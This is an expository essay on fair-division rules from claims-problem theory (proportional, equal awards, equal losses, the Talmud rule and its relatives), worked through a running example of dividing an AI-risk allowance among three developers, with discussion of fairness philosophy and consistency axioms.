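These averages equal the Talmud awards. Bosmans and Lauwers prove that random arrival and the Talmud rule agree whenever E is at least the sum of all requests except the largest and no more than the largest request, which here means any total from 80 to 120 units. Outside that range they can differ. At E = 140, random arrival awards about 13, 33 and 93, while the Talmud rule awards 10, 35 and 95. Awards from a randomly ordered queue are much less extreme on average than in any single year, but the average may matter little to a developer that arrives last and receives nothing.

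### The TAL family

An authority does not have to choose one of the four rules as it stands. The Talmud rule switches formulas at half of all requests, but it could switch at any other fraction. Moreno-Ternero and Villar call the resulting set of rules the *TAL family*. Each member has a parameter θ between 0 and 1:

- If E ≤ θC, then x_i = min(θc_i, λ).
- If E ≥ θC, then x_i = max(θc_i, c_i − μ).

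If the total is less than a fraction θ of the sum of all requests, nobody receives more than that fraction of their own request, and if it is larger, nobody receives less. Setting θ = 0 gives CEL, because the first case never applies to a positive total. θ = ½ gives the Talmud rule, and θ = 1 gives CEA. The dual of the rule with parameter θ is the rule with parameter 1 − θ, so the Talmud rule is the only self-dual member.

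| θ | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CEL) | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| ¼ | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 24 | 48 |
| ½ (Talmud) | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| ¾ | 15 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 1 (CEA) | 20 | 30 | 30 |

These are the awards from 80 units. For θ = ¼, the switch comes at 50 units, when the developers have 5, 15 and 30. The remaining 30 units all go to Developer 3, because its loss is still the largest after it receives them. For θ = ¾, the switch would come at 150 units, so the authority divides the 80 units equally, subject to upper limits of 15, 45 and 90. Developer 1 reaches its limit, and the other two share the remaining 65 units equally.

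Moreno-Ternero and Villar prove that a higher θ never makes the awards less equal by the Lorenz criterion. They describe θ as an index of the rule's distributive power, since a higher value gives more priority to claimants with small claims. An authority could adjust θ to set that priority, but raising it does not move every award in one direction. As θ rises from 0, Developer 2's award falls from 10 units to about 8.6 at θ = 0.14, rises to about 34.3 at θ = 0.57, then falls to 30 at θ = 1. At both ends of the range, Developers 2 and 3 both lose units as Developer 1's award increases.

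The awards for θ = 0.4 match those of the proportional rule because 0.4 is E/C, and at that value both rules give everyone the fraction θ of their request. But no single θ reproduces the proportional rule in every problem. If the authority kept θ at 0.4 when the allowance rose to 140, the awards would be 8, 36 and 96, while the proportional rule would award 14, 42 and 84.

The TAL family gives a second explanation of why the proportional and Talmud rules change places in the Lorenz ranking. In any problem, the proportional awards are the TAL awards for θ = E/C, and the Talmud awards are those for θ = ½. Since a higher θ means more equal awards, the Talmud rule gives more equal awards when E/C is below one half, and the proportional rule does when E/C is above it. When developers set their own requests, they partly control C, so inflated requests can change which rule is more equal. If developers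 requested their true needs of 20, 60 and 60, E = 80 would be above the midpoint of 70. Developer 3's request of 120 raises the midpoint above E.

### A guaranteed baseline

The TAL family produces the proportional awards only incidentally. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, May 2026) builds compromises between the proportional rule and CEA directly. The authority chooses a baseline of L units. Everyone first receives L, or their full request if that is smaller, and the authority then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet parts of the requests.

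With L = 20 and E = 80, each developer first receives 20 units, which leaves 20. Developer 1 now has its full request, and the unmet parts of the other two requests are 40 and 100. The remaining 20 units cover one seventh of each, so the final awards are 20, 25.7 and 34.3. A baseline of 10 would give 12.9, 24.7 and 42.4. A baseline of zero gives the proportional rule, and a baseline of 30, the CEA ceiling, gives CEA. The rule lowers any higher baseline to that ceiling. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show that raising L makes the awards more equal by the Lorenz criterion. They compare the structure with broadcasting revenue in the English Premier League, where clubs receive an equal share plus payments for performance.

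Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the rules in this family are the only ones that meet two conditions. First, every claimant must receive at least the baseline or their full request. Second, claimants above the baseline must not be able to change their combined award by shifting claims among themselves while all staying at or above the baseline. The second condition does not protect against a developer that asks for more, because it applies only when the group's combined request stays the same.

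L is a fixed number of units, while θ is a fraction. If the total and all requests were a hundred times larger, the awards under a rule with θ = ¾ would also be a hundred times larger. A baseline of L = 20 units would barely matter at that scale, and the awards would be close to proportional. An authority that wants the baseline to keep its relative value would have to revise L when the total changes.

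It also matters who sets L, because a baseline fixed in advance prevents one developer's request from changing the guarantee for the rest. An earlier compromise, the α_min rule of José-Manuel Giménez-Gómez and Josep Peris (2014), uses the smallest claim as the baseline if the total can cover it for everyone. In the example that is 20 units, so the awards are the same as above. Now suppose Developer 1 finds a safer method and lowers its request to 10. The baseline falls to 10, and the awards become 10, 25.6 and 44.4. Developer 3 gains slightly more than the 10 units Developer 1 gave up, and Developer 2 gets slightly less than before. If the authority had fixed the baseline at 20 in advance, Developer 2 would have received 28.6 units and Developer 3 41.4.

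Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also describe the dual family, which lies between the proportional rule and CEL. Each developer first loses L, or its whole request if that is smaller, and the allowance is then divided in proportion to what remains of each request. With L = 20, the remaining requests are 0, 40 and 100, and the 80 units are divided into awards of 0, 22.9 and 57.1. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that such a rule suits medical triage, where the most severely injured patient should come first when resources are scarce. When risk is being divided, the largest request comes from the developer with the most hazardous plans, and it is much less obvious that this developer should come first.

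## Whether asking for more risk should earn more

Under all four rules, a developer that raises its request while nothing else changes never gets less and often gets more. This is easy to defend for debts, because someone who lent 300 gave up more than someone who lent 100. But a developer may request more risk simply because it wants more, and a large request may come from a developer that has neglected safety.

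### Reasons to count requests

Requests give the authority information it would otherwise have to guess. If it ignored them and split the 80 units equally, each developer would get 26.7. Developer 1 planned to create only 20 units of risk, so it would have 6.7 units it couldn't use, while the other two would still be short. Requests also reflect scale. A developer that plans three systems will usually create more hazard than one that plans a single system of the same kind, so equal allowances would penalise the larger programme for its size.

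The philosopher John Broome's 1990 theory of fairness offers a moral reason as well. For Broome, a claim is a duty owed to a particular person to give them some of a good, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. He used "proportion" loosely. Heilmann and Wintein (2015), in *How to be fairer*, quote his explanation that equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more, and weaker claims "may not be simply overridden by stronger ones".

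If the size of a request measures the strength of a claim, three of the four rules break these conditions. With 80 units, CEL overrides Developer 1's claim by giving it nothing, and CEA gives Developers 2 and 3 30 units each, although Developer 3 asked for twice as much. The Talmud rule meets the conditions with 80 units, awarding 10, 30 and 40, but breaks them with 30 units, when it gives each developer 10. The proportional rule meets them in every claims problem.

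However, the size of a claim does not determine its strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, imagine that Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The claims differ in amount but are equally strong, because Romeo has as much reason to repay one friend as the other. Each should therefore get half of what he lent, so Abram gets 10 and Benvolio gets 30. In a second case, Anna works one day a week on a joint project and Beta works three, and the project earns 20. Both have a claim to a share of the same 20, but Beta's is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

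When a developer requests 60 units of risk, the authority learns how much the developer wants, but not how strong the developer's reason is or whether the authority has any duty to provide the units.

### Whether fairness requires the proportional rule

Even for genuine debts, philosophers disagree about whether fairness leads to the proportional rule. Benjamin Curtis argued in 2014 that it follows from the principle that we should satisfy every claim as far as possible while treating each claim equally. Heilmann and Wintein reply that CEA and CEL fit the principle just as well, because equal awards and equal losses also treat claims equally.

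Heilmann and Wintein then look for axioms that would make the principle precise enough to single out the proportional rule. A theorem Peyton Young proved in 1988 comes close. It shows that the proportional rule is the only one that hands out the whole amount, treats equals equally, is self-dual and gives the same result whether the authority divides the total at once or in two instalments. But they see no connection between fairness and the instalment condition, and without that condition the Talmud rule also qualifies.

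Requiring strictly larger awards for larger claims excludes the Talmud rule but still leaves rival rules, including one Heilmann and Wintein construct that switches between two formulas. If a failed bank owes its depositors 800, 400 and 200 euros, and its assets fall from 400.1 to 400 euros, the largest depositor's award under this rule jumps from about 160 to 229 euros. The jump looks arbitrary, but ruling it out requires comparing two different problems, and Curtis's principle covers only how to treat claims within a single problem.

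The same distinction matters when developers choose their own requests. Broome's condition that stronger claims require more satisfaction compares different claimants in one problem. *Strict claim monotonicity* compares two problems that differ only in the size of one claimant's claim, and requires that claimant to get strictly more when the claim is larger. The proportional rule satisfies it, but CEA does not, because it gives Developer 3 the same 30 units whether it requests 120 or 220. An authority could accept Broome's condition and still deny that a developer should get more for raising its own request.

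### Wishes and entitlements

Heilmann and Wintein concede that the proportional rule has some advantages over CEA and CEL if claims are duties. They suggest that the best rule depends on what the claims represent. If people claim resources they need to survive, CEA may be better because it gets more of them over a minimum. If the claims are investments in risky financial products, CEL may be more natural. A request for a risk allowance resembles neither case, because it is a plan to endanger others.

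Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, points out that if fairness consists only in satisfying claims proportionally, it cannot guide the distribution of goods that nobody is owed. He counts this against Broome's theory. A risk allowance looks like such a good, because no developer has a contract for any of it before the authority decides.

Wintein and Heilmann distinguish between absolute and notional claims. A person with an *absolute claim* should get the full amount regardless of who else has a claim. For example, something is wrong if Abram is repaid only 10 of the 20 he is owed. A *notional claim* is a claim to some part of an amount, where the size of that part depends on other people's claims. If Developer 2 had an absolute claim to its 60 units, the authority would wrong it by awarding 59. That is hard to believe about permission to risk a catastrophe, so the developers have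 at most notional claims.

Anna and Beta's claims are also notional, but together they have an absolute claim to the 20 they earned. The three developers did not jointly produce the public's tolerance for 80 units of risk, so they have no comparable group claim to all of it. Without an absolute claim, fairness between developers is only comparative, so awards of 4, 12 and 24 would be just as fair as 8, 24 and 48. An authority that wants to hand out the whole allowance must justify doing so by the benefits of AI development.

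Requests larger than the whole allowance are especially hard to defend as entitlements. Heilmann and Wintein see nothing in Broome's idea of a claim that would justify ignoring the part of a debt that exceeds the estate. But there is a reason to ignore the part of a risk request that exceeds the allowance, because no single developer could be entitled to create more risk than society permits everyone together. If the authority counted only 80 of the 120 units Developer 3 requested, the proportional awards would change from 8, 24 and 48 to 10, 30 and 40.

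### When a larger request reflects weaker safety

A developer's hazard depends on how much it does and how carefully. A request for 60 units could come from a developer planning three systems at 20 units each or from one planning a single system at 60. Equal treatment of equals requires the same award for both.

Suppose Developers 1 and 2 are the only applicants and plan the same system. Developer 1 needs 20 units after mitigation (tests and safeguards that reduce the hazard). Developer 2 has skipped mitigation and needs 60.

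| Rule | Awards to Developers 1 and 2 when E = 40 | Awards when E = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10, 30 | 7.5, 22.5 |
| CEA | 20, 20 | 15, 15 |
| CEL | 0, 40 | 0, 30 |
| Talmud | 10, 30 | 10, 20 |

If Developer 2 adopted the same mitigation as Developer 1, both would request 20 units. An allowance of 40 would cover both requests, and an allowance of 30 would give each developer 15 under any of the rules. The shortage at E = 40 is therefore entirely due to the missing mitigation. Under the proportional and Talmud rules, Developer 1 loses half of the 20 units it would otherwise receive, and under CEL it loses all of them.

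The extra units do not automatically make carelessness profitable. If a developer can scale its project to its award, Developer 2 can run half of its system with 30 units, but with mitigation it could run the whole system with 20. It gains by skipping mitigation only if that saves more than the lost half is worth. The public loses in either case, because with mitigation the same 40 units of hazard could support two full systems. Without it, they support one under the proportional and Talmud rules, two thirds of one under CEL, and one and a third under CEA.

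CEA protects Developer 1 because it fully grants any request up to an equal share of the total. But it can still award more to a developer that poses more hazard. With 60 units available, it would award 20 to Developer 1 and 40 to Developer 2. Developer 2 would have received only 20 if it had mitigated and asked for no more than it needed.

### Rights against risk

The people whom a catastrophe would harm are not claimants in this model. Unlike creditors in a bankruptcy, who compete for the debtor's money, developers compete for permission to endanger third parties. Philosophers have long asked whether people have a right against such risks, and Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites work on risk and rights from the 1970s onward.

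If people have an absolute right not to be exposed to risk, E must be zero and there is nothing to divide. An absolute right would also rule out driving and most industry, so a more workable version allows exposure when the risk is part of a fair system that leaves the exposed people better off. The 80 units would then have to be justified by what the public gains, and a developer's wish for a larger share would not in itself be a reason to grant one.

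Broome's theory can accommodate this objection. Heilmann and Wintein explain that he distinguishes claims from teleological reasons, which concern good results, and from side constraints, which determine what to do regardless of other reasons. The medical benefits of a new model would be a teleological reason to permit it, and a right against catastrophic risk could be a side constraint. Neither depends on how much risk the developer asked for.

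The objection concerns the size of the allowance more than the choice of rule, because the public faces 80 units of hazard under all four rules. But it also bears on who influences the division. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes classifying the people concerned as risk-exposed, beneficiaries or decision-makers, roles that can overlap, and then looking for ethically problematic combinations. A developer whose request helps determine its award is both a beneficiary and, to some extent, a decision-maker, while the public is exposed to the risk but submits no request.

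### Replacing or adjusting the request

One response is to base claims on need after standard mitigation. Suppose independent assessors conclude that the plans of Developers 1, 2 and 3 would need 15, 50 and 30 units if all three took standard safety measures. These needs total 95 units, more than the 80 available, so there is still a claims problem. The proportional rule now awards the developers about 12.6, 42.1 and 25.3 units, whereas Developer 3 would have received 48 if claims were based on requests. Broome accepts need as a ground for a claim, along with desert and agreement, although a project doesn't need risk in the sense that a patient needs medicine.

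This approach gives up much of the information that made requests useful. The authority has to decide which measures are standard, keep the list current and estimate how much hazard would remain, so its errors affect the awards. It also has to judge when two developers are planning comparable systems. A developer with an unusual design may be unable to use a standard measure and would then have to scale its project down.

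Another possibility is to keep the requests but weight them by an outside criterion, such as audited safeguards or expected public benefit. Wintein and Heilmann use the strength of a claim as its weight. In the two-developer case with 40 units, an auditor might give Developer 1 a weight of 3 and Developer 2 a weight of 1, because Developer 1's safeguards cut the hazard to a third. Both weighted requests are then 60, so each developer gets 20 units.

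With 50 units, an equal share would be 25, more than the 20 Developer 1 asked for. Wintein and Heilmann's *absolute priority rule* grants in full any claim smaller than an equal share and divides the rest among the others by weighted request, so the awards are 20 and 30. If every developer's weight were inversely proportional to its request, all weighted requests would be equal and the rule would give the same awards as CEA.

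If developers have different weights, two that both ask for 60 units can get different awards, so equal requests are no longer always treated equally. The authority can still promise equal treatment to developers with the same request and the same weight, but developers will then argue about the weights. A developer can still get a larger award by asking for more, unless its weight falls as its request rises.

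A third approach measures gains and losses from a reference point other than the request. Izquierdo and Rafels (2024), in *An egalitarian approach for the adjudication of conflicting claims*, give each claimant a reference amount r_i between zero and the claim. The award is

x_i = min(max(r_i + λ, 0), c_i),

where λ is the same for everyone and may be negative. Izquierdo and Rafels prove that this gives the possible division closest to the reference amounts, measured by the sum of squared differences. References of zero produce CEA, and references equal to the claims produce CEL. The proportional rule also fits if the formula includes weights equal to the claims, but no choice of reference amounts produces the Talmud rule.

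The authority could use the assessed needs of 15, 50 and 30 as reference amounts. They total 95, which is 15 more than the allowance of 80, so each developer gets 5 less than its reference amount, and the awards are 10, 45 and 25. If the allowance were 110, each would get 5 more than its reference amount, for awards of 20, 55 and 35. The requests would serve only as upper limits on the awards.

This works only if the reference amounts are set independently of the claims. Izquierdo and Rafels calculate theirs from the claims. In one version, each developer's reference is its own claim or the average claim, whichever is smaller. For claims of 20, 60 and 120, the references are 20, 60 and 66.7, and an allowance of 80 units is divided into awards of 0, 36.7 and 43.3. If Developer 3 raised its claim to 220, the average would rise to 100 and the awards would become 0, 20 and 60. Developer 3 would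 gain 16.7 units at Developer 2's expense.

Outside references also have a drawback. Izquierdo and Rafels prove that, for given claims, their unweighted rule satisfies order preservation at every total only if the reference amounts do. References of 15, 50 and 30 do not satisfy it, because Developer 3 made the largest request but has a smaller reference than Developer 2. To use these references, the authority would have to give up order preservation with respect to requests, one of the least controversial axioms in the theory. It could still require order preservation with respect to assessed needs, which the awards of 10, 45 and 25 satisfy.

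## Consistency when claimants leave or settle

Whether an authority divides risk by requests or by assessed needs, developers will not all finish the process at the same time. Developer 3 might accept its award and take out a licence in January while the other two are still disputing theirs. The authority then needs to know whether it can treat that licence as settled. If applying its rule again to the remaining developers and units gave different awards, every licence it issued would reopen the other developers' awards.

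A rule that never does this is *consistent*. Write R for the rule and x_i for what it awards claimant i from E. Some claimants leave with their awards and a group S stays. The group's requests are c_S, and the amount left for it, E_S, equals the sum of its members' awards. Consistency requires that

R_i(c_S, E_S) = x_i for every claimant i in S,

whatever the original problem and whoever leaves.

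The Talmud rule divides 80 units into 10, 30 and 40. If Developer 3 leaves with 40, the other two have 40 units to share and requests of 20 and 60. With two claimants, the Talmud rule is the contested garment rule. Developer 1 concedes the 20 units it did not request, Developer 2 concedes nothing, and they split the other 20 equally. They again get 10 and 30. The other three rules pass the same test:

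| Rule | Developer 3 leaves with | Units left | New awards to Developers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 48 | 32 | 8, 24 |
| CEA | 30 | 50 | 20, 30 |
| CEL | 70 | 10 | 0, 10 |
| Talmud | 40 | 40 | 10, 30 |

Consistency also removes one reason for developers to renegotiate. If Developers 1 and 2 pooled their awards and asked the authority to divide the pool by the same rule, each would get back its original award. Peyton Young's 1987 paper *On Dividing an Amount According to Individual Claims or Liabilities* presents consistency as a principle of justice: if a division is fair to a whole group, each subgroup should find its own part of it fair.

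Aumann and Maschler give an example of what can happen without consistency. When Oklahoma became a US state in 1907, the House of Representatives grew from 386 to 391 seats to give Oklahoma 5. Nothing else had changed, so the older states should have kept the seats they had. Under Alexander Hamilton's method of apportionment, which the country had used until 1901, New York would have lost a seat to Maine.

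Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson (2023), in *Partial-implementation invariance and claims problems*, study a version of consistency for claimants who collect their awards but stay on the register, as a licensed developer would. The authority sets the settled developer's request to zero, subtracts its award from E and applies the rule again, and nobody else's award may change. A rule can satisfy this version but violate consistency. Suppose an authority used CEA whenever its register listed an even number of developers and CEL whenever it listed an odd number. Settling a licence would not change anyone else's award, because the developer would stay on the register, but removing the developer would switch the rule. The two versions are equivalent for rules that ignore claimants who request nothing, as all four rules do.

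### One list that satisfies every pair

A single decision can't show whether a rule is consistent, but Aumann and Maschler also define a condition that can be checked on one list of awards. A list is *CG-consistent* if every pair of claimants divides its joint award as the contested garment rule would. The proportional awards of 8, 24 and 48 fail this test. Developers 1 and 2 receive 32 units between them, of which Developer 1 concedes 12 to Developer 2. Splitting the other 20 equally would give them 10 and 22 rather than 8 and 24. If Developer 1 regards the contested garment rule as just, it can object to this decision without knowing how the authority decides other cases.

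Aumann and Maschler prove that every claims problem has exactly one CG-consistent list of awards, the one that the Talmud rule selects. With ten developers, this list satisfies the condition for all 45 pairs at once.

The uniqueness proof relies on the fact that, under the contested garment rule, neither claimant gets less when the amount they share grows. Suppose that 10, 30, 40 and 12, 26, 42 were both CG-consistent divisions of the 80 units. Developers 1 and 2 share 40 units in the first division and 38 in the second, yet Developer 1 gets more in the second, so the contested garment rule can't produce both results.

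The same contradiction arises with any two different lists x and y that have the same total. Some claimant i gets more in y than in x, and some claimant j gets less. If i and j together get at least as much in y as in x, then j gets less from an amount that is no smaller. If they together get less in y, then i gets more from a smaller amount.

Aumann and Maschler show that at least one such list exists by letting the total grow from zero under the Talmud rule and following two of the claimants. As their joint award grows, the two claimants first split each increase equally, then the larger claimant receives all of it, and then they split it equally again. These are the same three stages as under the contested garment rule. Payments to other claimants affect only when each stage begins.

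The theorem explains the Mishna's division of all three estates among creditors owed 100, 200 and 300. Each cell below shows a pair's joint award and how the contested garment rule divides it.

| Estate | Claims of 100 and 200 | Claims of 100 and 300 | Claims of 200 and 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66⅔ into 33⅓, 33⅓ | 66⅔ into 33⅓, 33⅓ | 66⅔ into 33⅓, 33⅓ |
| 200 | 125 into 50, 75 | 125 into 50, 75 | 150 into 75, 75 |
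| 300 | 150 into 50, 100 | 200 into 50, 150 | 250 into 100, 150 |

With an estate of 100, each pair of creditors shares less than either creditor's claim, so neither concedes anything and they split their share equally. The division of 300 matches the proportional one only because the estate is half of the 600 owed, where the Talmud and proportional rules agree. Proportional division of 200 would give 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. The two smaller creditors would then share 100, and because each claims at least that much, the contested garment rule would give them 50 each instead of 33⅓ and 66⅔.

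Aumann and Maschler also show how to reach the same awards by settling with one creditor at a time. They take the idea from a comment in the Jerusalem Talmud, in which the second and third creditors combine their claims and tell the first to take 50 and go. In the AI example, Developers 2 and 3 jointly request 180 units against Developer 1's 20. Developer 1 concedes 60 of the 80 units, splits the other 20 with them and leaves with 10. Developers 2 and 3 then divide the remaining 70 units, receiving 30 and 40 respectively.

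This procedure needs a correction when the total is very small or very large. With 20 units, Developer 1 would leave with 10 and the others would get 5 each, even though they requested more. The procedure therefore switches to equal awards below 30 units and to equal losses above 170.

### The family of parametric rules

Many rules are consistent, so consistency leads to the Talmud rule only if the authority has already chosen the contested garment rule for cases with two claimants.

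Under a *parametric rule*, each award is a function f(c_i, λ) of the claimant's own request and a number λ, which is the same for all claimants and makes the awards add up to E. The function is continuous in λ and never falls as λ rises, going from 0 at the lowest λ to c_i at the highest. Any such rule is consistent. If Developer 3 leaves with f(120, λ), the same λ still gives the other two their old awards, which add up to exactly what is left.

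Young's theorem is the converse. As Thomson states it, only the parametric rules satisfy equal treatment of equals, continuity and consistency together. Continuity means that small changes in the requests or the total never cause large changes in the awards.

*How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* explains how the political scientist Marek Kaminski turned this idea into glassware. He showed how to build vessels, one for each debt, that divide a liquid correctly when someone pours in an amount equal to the estate. If thin tubes connect the vessels, the liquid stands at the same height in all of them, and that height plays the part of λ. The shape of the vessels determines the rule:

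- For the proportional rule, all vessels have the same height, and their widths are proportional to the requests.
- For CEA, all vessels have the same width and stand on the same floor, so larger requests have taller vessels.
- For CEL, the vessels are the same as for CEA, but they hang with their tops level.
- For the Talmud rule, each CEA vessel is in two halves. One stands on the floor, the other hangs from the ceiling, and a thin tube joins them.

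Closing the tube to Developer 3's vessel doesn't change the level in the other two, so their awards stay the same.

Young also shows that every consistent and continuous method optimizes an objective made up of separate terms, one for each claimant. CEA, for example, minimizes the sum of the squared awards. When Developer 3 leaves with 30 units, its term is fixed. If Developers 1 and 2 could then divide their 50 units with a smaller sum of squares than 20 and 30 give, the same change would have lowered the original sum, so the original awards would not have minimized it.

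The parametric family is much larger than the four rules. It includes the whole TAL family and a rule that Piniles proposed in 1861 to explain the Mishna. Piniles' rule applies CEA to half-claims until everyone has half, then applies CEA again to the other halves. From 80 units it awards 10, 30 and 40, the same as the Talmud rule. From 140 it awards 20, 45 and 75, while the Talmud rule awards 10, 35 and 95. *Priority and proportionality in bankruptcy* calls continuity and consistency classical properties that all the major families of rules satisfy. An authority that insists on them still needs another reason to prefer one of the four rules.

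Without equal treatment of equals, even more rules qualify, including some that few people would call fair. For example, an authority could rank the developers and fill their requests in that order. With the ranking 1, 2, 3, the awards from 80 units are 20, 60 and 0, and they stay the same no matter who leaves first. *A Characterization of a Family of Rules for the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Thomson, 2006) describes consistent rules that sort claimants into priority classes and meet each class's claims in full before the next receives anything, as bankruptcy law does with secured debts. The ranking has to be the same in every group. If Developer 1 came ahead of Developer 2 only while Developer 3 was present, Developer 3's departure would reverse their positions.

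### Rules that consistency excludes

The random arrival rule, which averages the awards from filling requests in every possible order, is not consistent. With 80 units, it awards 10, 30 and 40, as the Talmud rule does, and the two rules are identical for two claimants, so the inconsistency does not appear. With 140 units, random arrival awards 13.3, 33.3 and 93.3. If Developer 3 leaves with its award, 46.7 units remain. Developer 1 gets 20 of them if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its award is now 10 and Developer 2's is 36.7. Developer 3's settlement therefore moves 3.3 units from Developer 1 to Developer 2.

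The effect can be larger. Dietzenbacher and colleagues apply random arrival to the Mishna's three debts with an estate of 200, which gives awards of 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓. If the second creditor is paid and leaves, reapplying the rule to the remaining money raises the first creditor's award to 50.

Consistency also excludes proportional division with each request capped at the whole allowance, which awards 10, 30 and 40 from 80 units. After Developer 3 leaves with 40, only 40 units remain, so the authority must cut Developer 2's request from 60 to 40. Developers 1 and 2 then receive 13.3 and 26.7 instead of 10 and 30. Thomson reports that no consistent rule for larger groups gives pairs the same awards as this rule. Keeping the cap at 80 units after each settlement would avoid the problem here, because requests of 20 and 60 would still count in full.

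Guaranteed baselines run into the same difficulty if they depend on who is present. The α_min rule, whose baseline is the smallest request, awards 20, 25.7 and 34.3 from 80 units. When Developer 1 leaves with its 20, the smallest remaining request is 60. The 60 units left are not enough to give both developers that much, so the rule divides them equally, and Developer 2 gains 4.3 units from Developer 3. With a fixed baseline of 20, the remaining developers would have kept 25.7 and 34.3. Thomson proves that rules for pairs that divide equally up to a baseline and then proportionally extend consistently to larger groups only if the baseline is a constant, reduced to the smaller request when that is lower.

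### From pairs to larger groups

Two related properties connect a rule's awards for pairs with its awards for larger groups. *Bilateral consistency* requires consistency only when all but two claimants leave. *Converse consistency* requires the rule to choose a list of awards for the whole group if that list divides every pair's combined award as the rule would.

By Thomson's *Elevator Lemma*, if a bilaterally consistent rule and a conversely consistent rule agree whenever there are only two claimants, they agree for any number of claimants.

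The proof starts with the awards that A gives to three developers. Because A is bilaterally consistent, it would give each pair the same awards on its own. B gives the same awards as A for every pair, so it would give these awards too. Since B is conversely consistent, it must then choose the same awards for all three developers.

The four rules are conversely consistent, meaning that if a list of awards agrees with the rule for every pair of claimants, it is the rule's list for the whole group. Aumann and Maschler's uniqueness argument shows that at most one list can agree for every pair, and it applies to any rule under which neither member of a pair loses when their joint amount grows. Each of the four rules is also consistent, so its own list is the one that agrees for every pair.

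Economists can therefore prove a theorem for two claimants, where the mathematics is easier, and use the lemma to extend it to more. Thomson reports one such result, published by Moreno-Ternero and Villar in 2004. With two claimants, only the contested garment rule is self-dual and guarantees each claimant at least half of its request, or half of the amount being divided if that is less.

The case where Developers 2 and 3 share 80 units shows why. The guarantee gives Developer 2 at least 30 units. Self-duality applies the same guarantee to the 100 units that must be cut from the two requests, so Developer 2 must also give up at least 30 of the 60 units it requested. Its award must therefore be exactly 30. If consistency is added as an axiom and the guarantee is restated for larger groups, the Talmud rule is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms for any number of claimants.

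Some reasonable rules for pairs of claimants cannot be extended consistently to larger groups. Suppose half of the authority's board prefers CEA and the other half CEL, so they agree to average the two. From 80 units, the average awards are 10, 20 and 50. After Developer 3 leaves with 50, the other two share 30 units. CEA gives them 15 each and CEL gives them 0 and 30, so their new average awards are 7.5 and 22.5 rather than 10 and 20. Thomson proves that a weighted average of CEA and CEL for pairs has a consistent extension only if all the weight always goes to one of them. The board could still compromise with a TAL rule, since every rule in that family is consistent.

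Consistency also helps when claimants can choose their partners. Gallo and Klaus (2024), in *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems*, consider three researchers with claims of 2, 6 and 22. Any team of two or more receives half of what its members claim, and the members divide the money by a fixed rule. Under CEA, the third researcher gets 10 in a team with the first but only 8 in a team with the second. If the first and third work together, no other team would make all its members better off.

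Gallo and Klaus cite a general theorem showing that such a stable arrangement always exists if the rule is continuous and consistent and never lowers an award when a team's budget rises. AI developers could face a similar choice if an authority gave allowances to consortia, but the theorem takes every claim as given.

### Padded requests and abandoned projects

Consistency does not restrict how the claims arose. Suppose Developer 2 raises its request from 60 to 120 without changing its plans, and the authority divides 80 units proportionally. The awards change from 8, 24 and 48 to about 6.2, 36.9 and 36.9. If Developer 1 leaves with its 6.2, the other two split the rest equally and again get 36.9 each. The inflated request reduces Developer 3's award by about 11 units, but the new awards are just as consistent as the old ones.

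Settled awards are also secure only if the requests stay the same after the division. Suppose that Developer 3 has left with 40 units under the Talmud rule, and the authority then lets Developer 1 raise its request from 20 to 60. The two remaining developers now have equal requests, so they get 20 units each, which raises Developer 1's award from 10 and lowers Developer 2's from 30. An authority that wants licences to be final would therefore have to fix all requests before it issues the first licence.

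Honest corrections raise a similar problem. Suppose an audit finds that Developer 2 needs only 25 units. If the audit comes before anyone settles, the Talmud rule divides the 80 units into 10, 12.5 and 57.5, so Developer 3 gains most from the correction. If Developer 3 has already left with 40, the other two divide the remaining 40 units into 17.5 and 22.5, and Developer 1 gains instead. The consistent rule and the corrected request are the same in both cases, so the timing of audits can matter as much as the choice of rule.

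A developer that leaves without its award also poses a different problem from one that leaves with it. If Developer 3 cancels its project and returns its 40 units, the full 80 are available for the remaining requests of 20 and 60. Developer 1's award rises from 10 to 20 and Developer 2's from 30 to 60. Thomson treats such departures under separate axioms. One requires that a remaining claimant with a larger claim gain at least as much as one with a smaller claim, as Developer 2 does here. The authority could instead withdraw the 40 units, which would leave the other awards at 10 and 30 and halve the risk to the public.

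A project that stops during the year falls between these cases. If Developer 3 closes after creating 20 of its 40 units of hazard, only the other 20 can return to the pool. Developers 1 and 2 then share 60 units. Under the Talmud rule, they receive 10 and 50, so all 20 returned units go to Developer 2.

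## Revised budgets and guaranteed minimums

The total can also change after the authority has divided it. Suppose the authority sets the allowance at 140 units in January, then lowers it to 80 in February because of new evidence, while all the awards are still unused. The authority could ignore the January awards and divide the 80 units among the original requests of 20, 60 and 120, or it could use the January awards as the new requests.

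### Cuts and increases

*Endowment monotonicity* requires that nobody's award fall when the total grows, so a cut in the allowance never gives any developer more. Without it, a developer could benefit from a tighter safety limit at its competitors' expense. All four rules satisfy the axiom. Harless (2017) notes in *Endowment additivity and the weighted proportional rules for adjudicating conflicting claims* that it also prevents sudden jumps in awards. If the total rises by one unit and nobody loses, nobody can gain more than that unit.

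*Composition down* is more demanding. It requires the two ways of handling a cut to give the same awards. If R(c, E) is the list of awards for requests c and total E, then for any smaller total E′,

R(c, E′) = R(R(c, E), E′).

| Rule | Awards when E = 140 | 80 units divided by original requests | 80 units divided by earlier awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 14, 42, 84 | 8, 24, 48 | 8, 24, 48 |
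| CEA | 20, 60, 60 | 20, 30, 30 | 20, 30, 30 |
| CEL | 0, 40, 100 | 0, 10, 70 | 0, 10, 70 |
| Talmud | 10, 35, 95 | 10, 30, 40 | 5, 17.5, 57.5 |

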